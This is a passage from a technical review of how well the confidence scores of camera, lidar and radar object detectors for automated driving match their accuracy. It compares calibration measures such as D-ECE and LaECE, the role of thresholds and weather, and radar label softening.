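D-ECE depends only on whether each box passes the matching rule. Two detectors can have the same D-ECE although one draws tight boxes and the other's barely reach an IoU of 0.5. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, proposed the localisation-aware calibration error (LaECE) for this reason. For one class of object it is:

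Σⱼ (nⱼ / n) × |sⱼ − pⱼ × qⱼ|

In this sum, qⱼ is the mean IoU of the true detections in group j. LaECE is the average of the sum over all classes. Suppose the detections in the table are all cars and the true ones have a mean IoU of 0.80 in every group. The target scores then fall from 0.50, 0.65 and 0.88 to 0.40, 0.52 and 0.70. The error rises from 0.105 to 0.252 because the detector's scores are unchanged but are compared with lower targets.

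No set of scores can bring both D-ECE and LaECE to zero unless the box for every correct detection matches its object exactly. When Kuzucu and colleagues adjusted one detector's scores to reduce its D-ECE, that error fell from 12.8% to 0.9%, but its LaECE rose from 13.2% to 16.3%.

LaECE still treats a box with an IoU of 0.48 as worthless if the limit is 0.5. Kuzucu and colleagues removed the limit in a variant called LaECE0, in which the score should equal the IoU. For one class it is:

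Σⱼ (nⱼ / n) × |sⱼ − rⱼ|

Here rⱼ is the mean IoU of all the detections in group j, and a box that matches no object counts as zero. LaECE0 is again the average over the classes. If 30 of the 60 false detections in the table's top group are badly placed boxes on real cars, with a mean IoU of 0.40, the group's mean IoU is 0.73. This is slightly above LaECE's target of 0.70 because the badly placed boxes now contribute their IoU instead of zero.

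For the two cars in Kuzucu's street image, with IoUs of 0.74 and 0.48, the scores that would give no error are:

| Measure | Car with IoU 0.74 | Car with IoU 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| D-ECE | 1 | 0 |
| LaECE | 0.74 | 0 |
| LaECE0 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The LaECE0 target is more informative for a program that uses the box, but it makes the score harder for a person to interpret. Suppose 100 detections all score 0.5. The LaECE0 error would be zero if 50 of them were perfect boxes and the other 50 contained no object, but also if all 100 matched real objects with an IoU of 0.5. A driver would want to brake for only half of the detections in the first case and for all of them in the second.

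Another measure from Kuzucu and colleagues, LaACE0, separates the two cases. It compares each score with the IoU of its own box instead of a group average, so the error is 0.5 when half the boxes surround nothing and zero when every box has an IoU of 0.5.

### Which detections to count

Detectors can return far more boxes than there are objects. One that Oksuz and colleagues ran on COCO, a benchmark of everyday photographs, returned an average of 86 boxes per image, for about 7 objects. Most of the surplus boxes have very low scores, and they make a detector look better than it is. Suppose the detector in the table also returned 9,000 boxes that scored zero and matched nothing. Its D-ECE would drop from 0.105 to 0.0105 and its AUROC would rise from 71% to 99%, but the detections that anyone would act on would be the same. When Oksuz and colleagues added one-pixel dummy boxes, the LaECE fell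 as they added more, while average precision didn't change.

Testers therefore discard low-scoring boxes, often those below 0.3, before they calculate the error. The cut-off also affects the result. The detector in the table has a D-ECE of 0.105 at a cut-off of 0.5, 0.106 at 0.7 and 0.08 at 0.9. Kuzucu and colleagues compared five real detectors on COCO and found that the one with the worst D-ECE at a cut-off of 0.3 had the best at 0.7. They also tested Cal-DETR, a training method designed to produce calibrated scores. It beat the alternatives at the usual cut-off of 0.3, but at every other cut-off a simple adjustment to an ordinary detector's scores did better.

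Many papers report calibration (D-ECE) for the boxes that score above 0.3 but accuracy (average precision) for the 100 highest-scoring boxes in each image. A car that discards boxes below 0.3 never uses most of those 100, so the average precision doesn't describe the detector as that car would use it, though a reader may assume it does.

Using the same cut-off for both measures isn't enough. Popordanoska and colleagues computed both on the boxes scoring above 0.5. Kuzucu and colleagues object that average precision then favours detectors with inflated scores, because fewer of their boxes fall below the cut-off. At 0.5, the detector RS R-CNN appeared to beat ATSS by about 20 points. When Kuzucu and colleagues gave each detector its own threshold and used their preferred accuracy measure, the lead shrank to 0.8 points.

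That measure, the localisation-recall-precision error, adds up the false detections, the missed objects and a penalty between 0 and 1 for each imprecise box, then divides by the number of true detections, false detections and misses. If the boxes in the street scene were perfectly placed, the error would be 0.43 (6/14) at a threshold of 0.3, 0.42 (5/12) at 0.5 and 0.50 (5/10) at 0.8, so 0.5 is the best of the three thresholds. Kuzucu and colleagues find the best threshold for each detector on separate labelled images, then measure accuracy and calibration on the detections that pass it. This makes the comparison fairer, but the error treats a false detection and a miss as equally bad. An engineer who worries more about missing a pedestrian than about a false detection would choose a lower threshold and get a different calibration error.

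The way detectors are trained can also skew a comparison. Earlier studies had trained an ordinary detector on Cityscapes, a set of street images from German cities, with a schedule designed for a dataset about 40 times as large. Its D-ECE was 13.8%, compared with 8.4% for Cal-DETR. When Kuzucu and colleagues trained both detectors for longer and on larger images, both errors fell, and the ordinary detector's (2.9%) was now lower than Cal-DETR's (4.0%).

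### Discarding almost everything

None of the calibration errors counts missed objects, so a developer can often lower them by raising the confidence threshold until only the highest-scoring boxes remain. In the street scene, a threshold of 0.97 leaves only one car, scored 0.98, and the D-ECE is 0.02.

Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers*, make this objection to D-ECE and related measures, and object to average precision for the opposite reason, that it favours keeping every box. They studied DETR-type detectors, which return a fixed number of predictions per image, typically several hundred. Training leads these detectors to give one prediction per object a meaningful score and to push the scores of the others towards zero, even when their boxes are accurate. A box scored 0.02 may therefore fit a pedestrian well, and its score may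 be low only because another box already covers that pedestrian.

Park and colleagues propose an object-level calibration error that starts from the real objects instead of the predictions. The error rises if the system misses an object or keeps duplicate boxes that would normally be suppressed. It therefore tests the detector together with the rule that selects its boxes, which is closer to what appears on a screen. Engineers can compute it only on labelled data because it needs a list of the real objects.

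### What counts as a match

A stricter matching rule turns some true detections into false ones without changing their scores, so an overconfident detector looks even more overconfident. Küppers and colleagues measured a D-ECE of 19.2% for one camera detector when a match needed an IoU of at least 0.6, and 32.5% when it needed at least 0.75.

To fit the 2-metre matching rule for nuScenes, Beemelmanns and colleagues replace the IoU in LaECE with 1 − d/2, where d is the distance between the centres in metres, so a box one metre off scores 0.5. Neither the matching rule nor this formula takes account of the box's size or heading, so a car's box can score 1 even if it points across the road instead of along it. A D-ECE of 10% under the 2-metre rule means something different from 10% under an IoU rule, because the two rules set different standards for a correct detection.

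Averaging over several rules doesn't solve the problem. Popordanoska and colleagues averaged the error over ten IoU limits from 0.50 to 0.95, as is usual for average precision. A box with an IoU of 0.74 passes five of these limits and fails the other five. Kuzucu and colleagues show that if the box's score is s, its error is 1 − s under the limits it passes and s under those it fails, so its average error is 0.5 whatever s is.

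IoU also drops more for small objects when the predicted box is off by the same number of pixels. If a box is 3 pixels too far to the side, its IoU is 0.94 for an object 100 pixels wide but only 0.33 for one 6 pixels wide. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), a paper on finding people in infrared images from drones, argues that IoU fails as a test of correctness at such small sizes. It treats vehicle-mounted cameras as unaffected, which seems too optimistic, because a pedestrian far down the road may also be only a few pixels wide.

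### Errors that cancel out

A detector can have a D-ECE of zero and still be badly overconfident about pedestrians. Suppose it gives a score of 0.80 to 400 car detections and 100 pedestrian detections, and that 360 of the car detections and 40 of the pedestrian detections are correct. Overall, 400 of the 500 detections are correct, which matches the score exactly. But the precision is 0.90 for cars and 0.40 for pedestrians, which is half the score.

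Calculating the error separately for each class gives 0.10 for cars and 0.40 for pedestrians, an average of 0.25. LaECE is defined as this kind of average, and Beemelmanns and colleagues average all their measures over classes because common classes would otherwise dominate the result. A rare class then counts as much as a common one, even if its error comes from a few dozen detections and is mostly noise.

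The same cancellation can happen between parts of the image. Küppers and colleagues found that one detector's error grew towards the edges, where pedestrians stepping off the pavement often appear. They therefore defined D-ECE so that testers can also group detections by the position and size of the box. For another detector, a correction based on the score alone reduced the ordinary D-ECE to 1.3%, but the error was 10.7% when they also grouped by width and height. Part of that increase comes from using more and smaller groups. But a correction that also used the box's size reduced the 10.7% to 4.7%, so more than half of the 10.7% was real error that the ordinary D-ECE had hidden.

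Testers who choose how to split the data can only use properties they think of, such as class, position, distance or time of day. Lane describes a diagram that finds splits automatically, dividing each group of similar scores into the two parts whose accuracy differs most. This method needs access to features of the input data that some systems don't provide.

### Is the empty road empty?

All these measures start from a list of boxes or labelled objects. But drivers also draw conclusions from the parts of a display where nothing appears, and a planning program has to check whether the stretch of road on its planned path is free. An ordinary detector gives no probability that an area is free.

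Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk (2025), in *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space*, built a camera detector that estimates the probability that a region is empty. Their network estimates the expected density of object centres at every pixel. Adding up these values over a region gives the expected number of centres in it, Λ, and the probability that the region contains none is e^(−Λ). This probability is 95% when Λ is 0.05 and 50% when Λ is 0.7. The formula comes from the Poisson point process, a standard model in spatial statistics for events scattered over an area.

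To test it, Riedlinger and colleagues placed 50 random boxes in each Cityscapes test image, calculated the probability that each was empty, and compared the probabilities with the labels. For boxes of 1,000 pixels, the calibration error was 0.0029. A network of the same design that classified each pixel separately, like the networks that produce the heat maps, had an error of 0.2245. It calculates the probability that a box is empty by multiplying the "road" probabilities of all the pixels in it. Even if every pixel is 99.9% likely to be road, multiplying 1,000 of these values gives only 37%. The classifications of neighbouring pixels are usually right or wrong together, so multiplying gives far too low a probability for empty road.

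Riedlinger and colleagues also report an error of 0.9915 for two well-known detectors, Faster R-CNN and CenterNet, when they combined the detectors' internal scores in the same way. An error that large is possible only if nearly all the test boxes were empty and the detectors gave almost all of them a near-zero probability of being empty. A program that gave every box a 99% probability of being empty would therefore also have had a very small error, which makes the 0.0029 less impressive than it looks. The reliability diagram is better evidence, because it shows the new model staying fairly close to the diagonal across the range, with some error in the middle.

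The test is also lenient because it counts a region as empty if it contains no object's centre, so a region on the front door of a nearby car may pass as empty. Riedlinger and colleagues ran a stricter version in which the region must not overlap any object's box, and the errors on Cityscapes rose to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the network and the size of the region. Their models were less accurate as ordinary detectors, with average precision between 49% and 55%, compared with 59% for Faster R-CNN and 57% for CenterNet.

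Such a model could report a 30% chance that someone is in the gap between the parked cars, where an ordinary detector returns nothing for the child. It can learn to do this only from training images with labels for partly hidden children. People can't label a child completely hidden by a car, so even a calibrated probability for a region of the image doesn't cover the road behind the car.

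## Do camera and lidar detectors' scores match how often they are right?

The scores mostly don't match how often the detectors are right, although higher scores usually go with more true detections. In a 2026 test on city streets, a camera detector's raw network scores differed from its actual precision by an average of 9 percentage points, and a lidar detector's by nearly 16. Simulated snow, fog and sensor faults widened the gaps to 13 and more than 22 points. The error varies a lot between detectors, and within a single detector it varies with the object's class, size and position in the image.

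### A camera and a lidar on the same streets

Beemelmanns and colleagues ran the 2026 test on nuScenes, whose recordings from Boston and Singapore include data from six cameras and a lidar. They compared PETR, which uses the camera images, with a lidar detector they call SECOND, after the component that processes the laser points. The rest of the network is the same in both, so the test mostly compares sensors rather than designs.

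Both detectors were trained on the standard training recordings and tested on 60% of the validation recordings, using the 2-metre matching rule. Each error is an average over ten classes, from cars to traffic cones, and over twelve cut-offs, from 0.05 to 0.60, because the choice of cut-off can change the result so much.

| | Camera (PETR) | Lidar (SECOND) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean average precision | 38% | 55% |
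| D-ECE, normal conditions | 8.6% | 15.5% |
| D-ECE, simulated corruptions | 13.0% | 22.5% |
| LaECE, normal conditions | 27.2% | 17.4% |
| LaECE, simulated corruptions | 29.1% | 21.6% |

The lidar detector was far more accurate than the camera detector, but its scores matched its precision less closely, so an engineer who chose it for its accuracy would have got less reliable probabilities.

The order reverses on LaECE, which also measures whether the score reflects how well the box is placed. This is probably because a lidar measures distance directly, while a camera detector has to infer it from the image and often puts the box too near or too far away. Suppose 100 camera detections all score 0.9, and 90 of them have box centres that are 1.2 metres off. Only those 90 pass the 2-metre rule, so the D-ECE is zero. But each has a placement quality of only 0.4, so the score should have been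 0.36 (0.9 × 0.4) and the LaECE is 0.54. D-ECE is more useful for judging scores meant for a driver, and LaECE for judging scores used by a program that plans a path round the object.

Beemelmanns and colleagues describe the lidar detector's scores as overconfident, and its reliability diagram supports this, but scores must have been below precision for some combinations of class and score range. Under corruption, the detector's LaECE (21.6%) was lower than its D-ECE (22.5%). LaECE's target scores are never higher than D-ECE's, so if every group's scores had been too high, LaECE would have been at least as large as D-ECE. A reader who lowered every lidar score would have made scores less accurate in the groups where they were already too low.

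### Snow, fog and another city

The corruptions come from MultiCorrupt, a set of programs that damage nuScenes recordings at three levels of severity. The programs added snow, fog and motion blur to both the camera images and the lidar data. They also made the camera images too bright or too dark, removed laser beams and points from the lidar data, and shifted the whole point cloud. D-ECE rose by about half for both detectors. Because the detectors were tested on different corruptions, the figures don't show which sensor works better in bad conditions. They also don't show how either would perform in real snow, which may also cover the lens or change how people walk and drive.

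LaECE rose by only 1.8 points for the camera and 4.2 for the lidar, compared with 4.5 and 7.0 for D-ECE. Part of this difference follows from the formula. If an overconfident group's precision falls by 10 points and nothing else changes, its D-ECE rises by 10 points, but its LaECE rises by 10 points times the placement quality, or 5 points if that quality is 0.5. A detector with badly placed boxes can therefore lose a lot of precision while its LaECE changes little.

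In a separate test, Beemelmanns and colleagues trained PETR on the Boston recordings and tested it in Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. Its D-ECE was 10.1%, compared with 8.6% for the version trained on both cities. Some of this modest increase may come from having fewer training images rather than from the change of city.

PETR also estimates how far off its boxes may be, and that estimate was much less reliable in Singapore. Beemelmanns and colleagues tested it by calculating intervals that should contain a given share of the real positions and counting how many they actually contained. If intervals meant to contain 80% contain only 70%, the gap is 10 points. The average gap over all shares from 0 to 100% was 4.4 points for the version trained on both cities, 5.1 under the simulated corruptions, and 10.1 in Singapore. The gap more than doubled in Singapore, which is hard to reconcile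 with their argument that the geometry of objects changes relatively little from city to city. A system's scores for whether an object is there could therefore stay reasonable while its estimates of position error become much too low or too high.

### Fourteen detectors on everyday photographs

Two detectors are too few to say what is normal. Kuzucu and colleagues tested 14 camera detectors on everyday photographs from COCO in 2024, including several that were then among the most accurate available. They used LaECE0, in which the score should equal the box's IoU. The errors ranged from 10.6% to 34.4%. Ten of the 14 are listed here from the least to the most accurate, with the localisation-recall-precision error as the measure of accuracy (lower is better for both):

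| Detector | Detection error | Calibration error (LaECE0) |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 60.4% | 27.0% |
| ATSS | 59.5% | 19.1% |
| Deformable DETR | 57.3% | 12.7% |
| UP-DETR | 55.8% | 34.4% |
| DINO | 53.6% | 13.6% |
| GLIP | 49.0% | 13.0% |
| Grounding DINO | 46.9% | 13.8% |
| Co-DETR | 41.5% | 10.8% |
| EVA | 41.2% | 17.4% |
| MoCaE | 40.7% | 10.6% |

More accurate detectors tended to be better calibrated. Across all 14, the rank correlation between detection error and calibration error is about 0.56, where 1 would mean identical rankings. There were large exceptions, though: UP-DETR was slightly more accurate than Deformable DETR but had nearly three times its calibration error, and EVA and Co-DETR were almost equally accurate but had calibration errors of 17.4% and 10.8%. A detector's published accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether its detections scored 0.9 are correct 90%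 of the time.

GLIP and Grounding DINO are vision-language detectors, which look for objects described in words instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. They were more accurate than DINO, an ordinary detector, but their calibration errors were within one percentage point of its 13.6%. Training on language as well as images seems to have improved their detection but not their calibration. These results come from everyday photographs, and may differ for street scenes or newer models.

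Some of the LaECE0 error comes from boxes that fit loosely rather than from overconfidence, so the score is probably more accurate than the table suggests when a person reads it as "chance that this is a car".

### Where the differences come from

Kuzucu and colleagues attribute part of the gap between Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR to training. Faster R-CNN is trained with the usual penalty, −ln p, where p is the score for the correct class. Deformable DETR is trained with the focal loss, which multiplies that penalty by a power of (1 − p), often the square. At a score of 0.9, the usual penalty is 0.105, while the focal loss with the square is 0.001, so raising the score further barely reduces the loss. Schwaiger, Henne and colleagues also found in *From Black-Box to White-Box* (2021) that the focal loss lowers a detector's average score.

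Schwaiger and colleagues measured calibration before and after non-maximum suppression, which removes duplicate boxes, and found that this step can make a well-calibrated detector overconfident. This could happen because real objects tend to attract more duplicates than stray patterns do, so suppression removes more true boxes than false ones. Suppose ten overlapping boxes on a real car and one stray box on a hedge all score 0.9. Before suppression, ten of the 11 boxes are on a car, so the precision is 0.91 and the scores are about right. Suppression leaves one box on the car and one on the hedge, so the precision drops to 0.50, but both boxes still score 0.9.

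Calibration can also depend on how engineers prepare the sensor data. In *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained detectors to find people in images from thermal cameras, which record heat and so work in the dark. When the network received the real temperature difference between each person and the surroundings, the calibration error was 14.2%. The error was about 5% when they removed the absolute temperature scale, or shuffled the differences so that they no longer belonged to the right people. More informative input can apparently make a network more overconfident. These results come from one type of network, trained with a method that other researchers suspect distorts confidence.

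### A detector that kept its calibration in fog

Fog doesn't always raise the calibration error. Kuzucu and colleagues trained Deformable DETR on Cityscapes, a set of German street images, and tested it on 250 images in three conditions. The fog was simulated, with visibility of 600, 300 and 150 metres. For the last row, they applied 15 kinds of image damage, such as noise, blur and frost, at three levels of severity.

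| Images | Calibration error (LaECE0) | Detection error |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 20.3% | 57.2% |
| Foggy | 18.5% | 69.4% |
| Otherwise corrupted | 21.4% | 80.2% |

In fog, the detector performed much worse, but its confidence scores matched the quality of its boxes slightly better. This is probably because missed objects count only toward the detection error, and fog may make the detector miss the hardest ones.

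In an invented example, a street has ten cars nearby and ten far away. In clear weather the detector reports all 20. The nearby cars have a mean score of 0.90 and a mean IoU of 0.85, a gap of 0.05. The distant ones have a mean score of 0.60 and a mean IoU of 0.45, a gap of 0.15. The calibration error is the average gap, 0.10, and the detection error is 0.35. In fog the distant cars' scores fall below the operating threshold, and the nearby cars have a mean score of 0.85 and a mean IoU of 0.80. Losing the worst-calibrated detections lowers the calibration error to 0.05, but missing ten cars raises the detection error to 0.60.

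Someone watching the screen can trust the remaining boxes about as much as before, but nothing on the screen shows that half the cars are no longer detected. An engineer who monitored only calibration would wrongly conclude that the detector was working well in fog.

The same pattern appears more weakly on everyday photographs. Under the 15 kinds of damage, Deformable DETR's calibration error on COCO rose from 12.7% to 14.6%, while its detection error rose from 57.3% to 71.5%. On photographs from a different collection, its calibration error was 16.4% and its detection error was 72.0%. The calibration errors of three networks that outline objects instead of drawing boxes rose by 0.6 to 1.5 points under the same damage. But calibration does not always stay stable in fog. A version of Deformable DETR that Kuzucu and colleagues trained with an extra penalty for miscalibration had a calibration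 error of 16.8% on clear Cityscapes images and 24.4% on foggy ones.

The nuScenes detectors lost much more calibration under corruption than this one did, which may be because the studies used different measures, matching rules, thresholds and kinds of corruption. Beemelmanns and colleagues included boxes that scored as low as 0.05, whereas Kuzucu and colleagues discarded detections below a threshold they had tuned on clear images. If bad weather mostly adds low-scoring false detections, a low threshold would include more of them in the calculation than a higher one.

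The Cityscapes detector's measured calibration also depends heavily on which measure is used, even on clear images. Kuzucu and colleagues report a D-ECE of 3.2%, which is close to calibrated, but a LaECE of 20.8%. Loose boxes explain some of the difference. Averaging may explain more, because the D-ECE pools all detections, most of them probably cars and people, while the LaECE gives each of the eight classes equal weight. Because the 3.2% pools all detections, it is not comparable with PETR's 8.6%, which is an average over classes.

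### The same score on different objects

A single error figure for a whole detector doesn't show which of its scores are wrong. Küppers and colleagues found that the error of R-FCN, an older camera detector, grew towards the edges of the image, and Schwaiger and colleagues found the same tendency in their own tests. When the edge of the image cuts a car in half, less of the car is visible and the full box is harder to draw, so precision may fall faster there than the scores do.

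Küppers and colleagues also compared three detectors with and without grouping the detections by box width and height. SSD had a D-ECE of 6.6% when they grouped by score alone and 11.4% when they added box size. For Faster R-CNN, the figures were 19.2% and 18.3%. Much of SSD's advantage on the simpler measure seems to have come from scores that were too high at some sizes and too low at others, so the errors cancelled out, though smaller groups also add some noise. Faster R-CNN's scores were probably too high at most sizes, so there was little to cancel.

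In *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector*, Gilg, Teepe and colleagues divided the detections of CenterNet, a camera detector, on COCO photographs into three equal groups by box size within each class. For people, the relationship between score and precision differed among the groups, so a small box and a large box that both scored 0.6 had different chances of being right. The detector gave no small "person" box a score above 0.86, so a display that showed only people scored 0.9 or higher would have left out every small figure in those photographs.

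An object's height in a camera image is its real height times the focal length, divided by its distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall is 170 pixels high at 10 metres and 34 pixels high at 50 metres. So if detections with the same score are correct more often for one box size than another, their accuracy will also differ between near and far pedestrians, although a small box may also be a nearby child. Lidar has a similar problem, because the number of laser points on an object falls roughly with the square of the distance. If a pedestrian at 10 metres reflects 100 points, the same person at 50 metres reflects about four.

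Beemelmanns and colleagues tested the effect of distance directly, but for box positions rather than confidence scores. They fitted a straight-line formula that predicts a box's likely position error from only the object's class and distance. For PETR, the formula's average gap between stated and actual coverage was 2.4 points, compared with 4.4 for the network's own estimate, which was based on the images. For the lidar detector, the two were about equal, at 4.7 points. The comparison favours the formula, because they fitted it to held-out recordings from the same dataset.

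The size of the error depends at least as much on the object's class. When Beemelmanns and colleagues corrected the lidar detector's scores with one curve for all ten classes, the D-ECE was still 9.9%, but with a separate curve for each class it fell to 1.9%. The uncorrected scores must therefore have been off by different amounts for different classes, and perhaps in different directions. Scores may be especially unreliable for rare classes. Kuzucu and colleagues tested three detectors on a dataset with about 1,000 classes, many with only a few examples, and measured LaECE0 errors of 25% to 26%. Only two of their 14 detectors did worse than that on the 80 common classes of COCO. Driving systems also encounter objects that were rare in their training data, such as horses, wheelchairs or fallen trees.

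### Higher scores still mean more true detections, mostly

Scores with calibration errors of this size can still be useful for ranking detections. Gilg and colleagues argue that, within one class, precision usually rises with the score, because training rewards the network for giving higher scores to boxes that are more likely to be right. Even small differences between scores carry information. When they replaced CenterNet's scores with seven levels for each class and size group, its mean average precision fell from 40.1% to 35.7%. Interpolating between the levels restored the original order within each group and recovered 1.8 of the 4.4 points. Most of the remaining loss came from levels estimated from too few detections.

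Ranking detections by score becomes less reliable when detections of different sizes share one list. Suppose a detector gives 100 large boxes a score of 0.70, and 60 of them are true. It gives 100 small boxes a score of 0.60, and 80 of them are true. A threshold of 0.65 keeps the large boxes, with a precision of 0.60, and discards the small ones, with a precision of 0.80. The AUROC is 38%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. If the two groups swapped scores, it would be 62%. Applying a single increasing function to all the scores cannot correct the order, because the large boxes would still rank higher.

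Gilg and colleagues prove a general version of the point. Average precision is calculated by going down the list of detections from the highest score, so a true detection near the top raises the precision at every later step. If detections are right or wrong independently of each other, the expected average precision is highest when the list is in order of each detection's actual chance of being true. Any group of boxes that scores too high or too low for its precision breaks that order. The loss was small in practice, with the size bias lowering mean average precision by at most 0.6 points across a range of detectors. That figure is an average over many classes, so the loss for one class could be larger, but it suggests that real detectors order their detections much better than the invented one does.

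Scores can also separate familiar scenes from unfamiliar ones. Oksuz and colleagues trained two detectors on nuImages, a set of driving images, then tested them on 45,000 driving images from another dataset and 110,000 images that contained none of the objects they had learned. They calculated each image's uncertainty by subtracting each detection's score from 1 and averaging the three lowest results. When a driving image was paired with an unfamiliar image, the unfamiliar one had the higher uncertainty in 97% to 98% of pairs. The test was fairly easy, since many of the unfamiliar images showed wildlife or close-ups of house numbers. The figure was still 95% for the unfamiliar photographs most like the training images.

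In a related test with everyday photographs, Oksuz and colleagues found that the uncertainty grew as they damaged the images more severely, and that average precision fell as uncertainty grew. They think the scores stay reliable because training includes far more background than objects, perhaps 1,000 times as many candidate boxes, so a detector learns to give low scores to most things it doesn't recognise.

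The method depends on using only the most confident detections. When Oksuz and colleagues averaged over all detections, the two driving detectors' results fell to 84% and 92%, probably because an image with a few objects can have dozens of stray low-scoring boxes. With only three boxes, though, an image's uncertainty can be low even when the detector misses an object. The three highest scores in the street scene were 0.98, 0.96 and 0.93, all for cars, so the image's uncertainty was only 0.04. The child between the parked cars had no score, so did not affect that figure.

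## Do radar classifiers' scores match how often they are right?

Far fewer researchers have tested whether confidence scores match accuracy for radar than for cameras and lidar, and the results for radar are worse. Patel, Beluch and colleagues (2021) describe their study, *Investigation of Uncertainty of Deep Learning-based Object Classification on Radar Spectra*, as the first on the question. In a scene it had not been trained on, their classifier named only 59% of the objects correctly, although its scores averaged about 0.90. The group published a follow-up the same year, but hardly anyone seems to have measured this for driving radar since.

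### Seven kinds of object, two scenes

The classifier is a small neural network that takes a cut-out from the radar's spectrum, the grid of signal strengths the radar computes before it picks out reflections. Each cut-out surrounds one object, and the network divides a total score of 1 among seven classes: car, motorbike, bicycle, pedestrian, baby carriage, stop sign and construction barrier. There is no class for an empty patch, so the test measures whether the network names objects correctly, not whether it can tell an object from noise.

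Only the test car moved, driving through the scenes along several routes. Patel and colleagues trained the network on repeated drives through one scene and held back one repetition for testing. They used a second scene only for testing, with a different layout, different routes and some different objects, such as another model of car.

Holding back a whole drive for testing matters because radar readings taken a few milliseconds apart are almost identical. If engineers shuffle the readings from one drive before splitting them into training and test sets, the test set consists of near copies of the training readings, and the network looks better than it is.

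| | Familiar scene | New scene |
|---|---|---|
| Objects named correctly | 81.7% | 59.4% |
| Calibration error | 11.7% | 30.7% |
| Mean score of wrong answers | 0.82 | 0.85 |

The calibration error is the classifier's counterpart of D-ECE. If the scores were too high throughout, as the reliability diagrams suggest, the average score is the accuracy plus this error, or about 0.93 in the familiar scene and 0.90 in the new one. Accuracy fell by 22 points in the new scene while the average score fell by 3, so an engineer watching only the scores would hardly have noticed that the network was now wrong two times in five.

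The same arithmetic gives a mean score in the new scene of about 0.94 for right answers and 0.85 for wrong ones. Higher scores still went with more right answers, but the difference is small if the aim is to filter out mistakes with a threshold.

The camera detector that Beemelmanns and colleagues trained in Boston lost much less calibration in Singapore than the radar network did in its own test. But the camera detector's training data came from many streets, whereas the radar network's came from one staged scene.

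### Noise, sandbags and concrete blocks

Patel and colleagues also damaged the spectra artificially, at three levels of severity. Accuracy fell to 75.9%, 51.3% and 37.3%, but the scores stayed high, so the calibration error grew at each level. They acknowledge that the damage doesn't accurately reproduce real interference, but the test does show that the network can still give high scores when most of its answers are wrong.

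A harder test used recordings of five kinds of object that were not in the network's training data, including metal objects, sandbags and concrete blocks. None of the network's seven classes fits these objects, so every answer is wrong. The network still gave one class a very high score, when the best it could do was spread its score evenly, at 0.14 per class.

This classifier did worse than the camera detectors in the previous section did on unfamiliar images. This may be because, unlike a detector, it had no background examples from which to learn to give low scores.

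### A correction that fits one scene

Patel and colleagues then tried three methods of recalibration, which adjust a trained network's scores using separate labelled data:

| | Error, familiar scene | Error, new scene | Mean score of wrong answers, new scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 11.7% | 30.7% | 0.85 |
| Temperature scaling | 6.4% | 22.4% | 0.74 |
| I-Max | 1.1% | 15.5% | 0.66 |
| Gaussian process | 1.9% | 13.4% | 0.62 |

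The two more flexible methods removed most of the error in the familiar scene. In the new scene, even the lowest error after correction was higher than the familiar scene's error before correction.

All three methods learned their correction from a drive through the familiar scene, where the scores were about 12 points too high. In the new scene the scores were 31 points too high, but the methods had no data to learn this from. Subtracting 12 points from every score there would have left an error of about 19 points, and the three methods left errors of between 13 and 22. The corrections barely changed the accuracy, which stayed at about 59%.

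Patel and colleagues favour I-Max for use in cars because the Gaussian process, which repeats its calculation several times per object, takes nearly 50 times as long. The group helped invent I-Max, but the measurements support the choice.

### Softer labels for faint echoes

Distance makes radar data ambiguous. The signal spreads out on its way to the object and again on its way back, so the received power falls with the fourth power of the distance. The same object returns 256 times less power at 40 metres than at 10. In the follow-up, *Improving Uncertainty of Deep Learning-based Object Classification on Radar Spectra* (Patel, Beluch and colleagues, 2021), a stop sign at 35 metres appears as a single small peak, barely above the noise. A pedestrian could produce a similar peak, and so could a car at 80 metres.

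The training label gives "stop sign" a value of 1 at any distance, so training pushes the score for that faint peak towards 1 as well.

Patel and colleagues therefore softened the labels. They took a share ε away from the correct class and spread it over all the classes. In one version the share depends on the distance R:

ε = 1 − e^(−0.5 × (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min))

R_min and R_max are the shortest and longest distances in the training data. The share is 0 for the nearest objects, 0.22 halfway and 0.39 for the farthest. If it is spread evenly over the seven classes, the correct class keeps a value of 1, 0.81 and 0.66 at those distances. Another version uses received power instead of distance, so the correct class keeps a higher value for a car, which reflects strongly, than for a stop sign at the same distance.

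They tested the networks in the second scene and in a third one, where the car drove straight towards the objects:

| Training labels | Error, second scene | Error, third scene |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.7% | 19.1% |
| Softened by 0.1 for every object | 10.8% | 10.2% |
| Softened by distance | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| Softened by received power | 3.6% | 3.3% |

More than half of the improvement came from softening every label by the same amount, which requires no knowledge of radar. The radar-specific versions helped most with distant objects. Their error stayed roughly constant with distance, while the other two networks' error grew.

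The ordinary network's calibration error was 22.7% in the follow-up, lower than the 30.7% in the first study, although both figures come from the second scene. The follow-up included objects up to 43 metres away instead of 30, and accuracy was lower, at 52.5%. The average score must have fallen by more than accuracy did, to around 0.75 from 0.90, perhaps because the faint, distant objects in the training data had already led the network to give lower scores. Softened labels therefore can't be credited with cutting the error from 30.7% to 3.6%, and the results don't show that they beat recalibration's 13.4%.

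Patel and colleagues chose the method's settings without using the new scenes, which counts in its favour. But they give calibration errors only for those scenes, where the best network was right 53.5% and 57.8% of the time. In the familiar scene, where networks are right much more often, scores lowered this far could be too low. Even with well-matched scores, the best network was wrong more than 40% of the time in both new scenes.

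Both studies come from one research group and used one radar set-up and a few static scenes. The follow-up's test sets contain about 405,000 readings, but these come from only two scenes, a small sample for judging how scores carry over to a new place. Another radar could also give different results because, as Ulrich and colleagues noted, spectra depend heavily on the sensor. A later review, *Towards Deep Radar Perception for Autonomous Driving*, cites the first study for its account of overconfident radar classifiers, so it adds no independent evidence.

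### The pedestrian behind the wall

Patel and colleagues tested labels for real objects, but radar also reports ghosts, the false objects that reflected signals create. A car radar's waves are about 4 millimetres long, so many surfaces that scatter light are smooth enough to reflect radar like a mirror.

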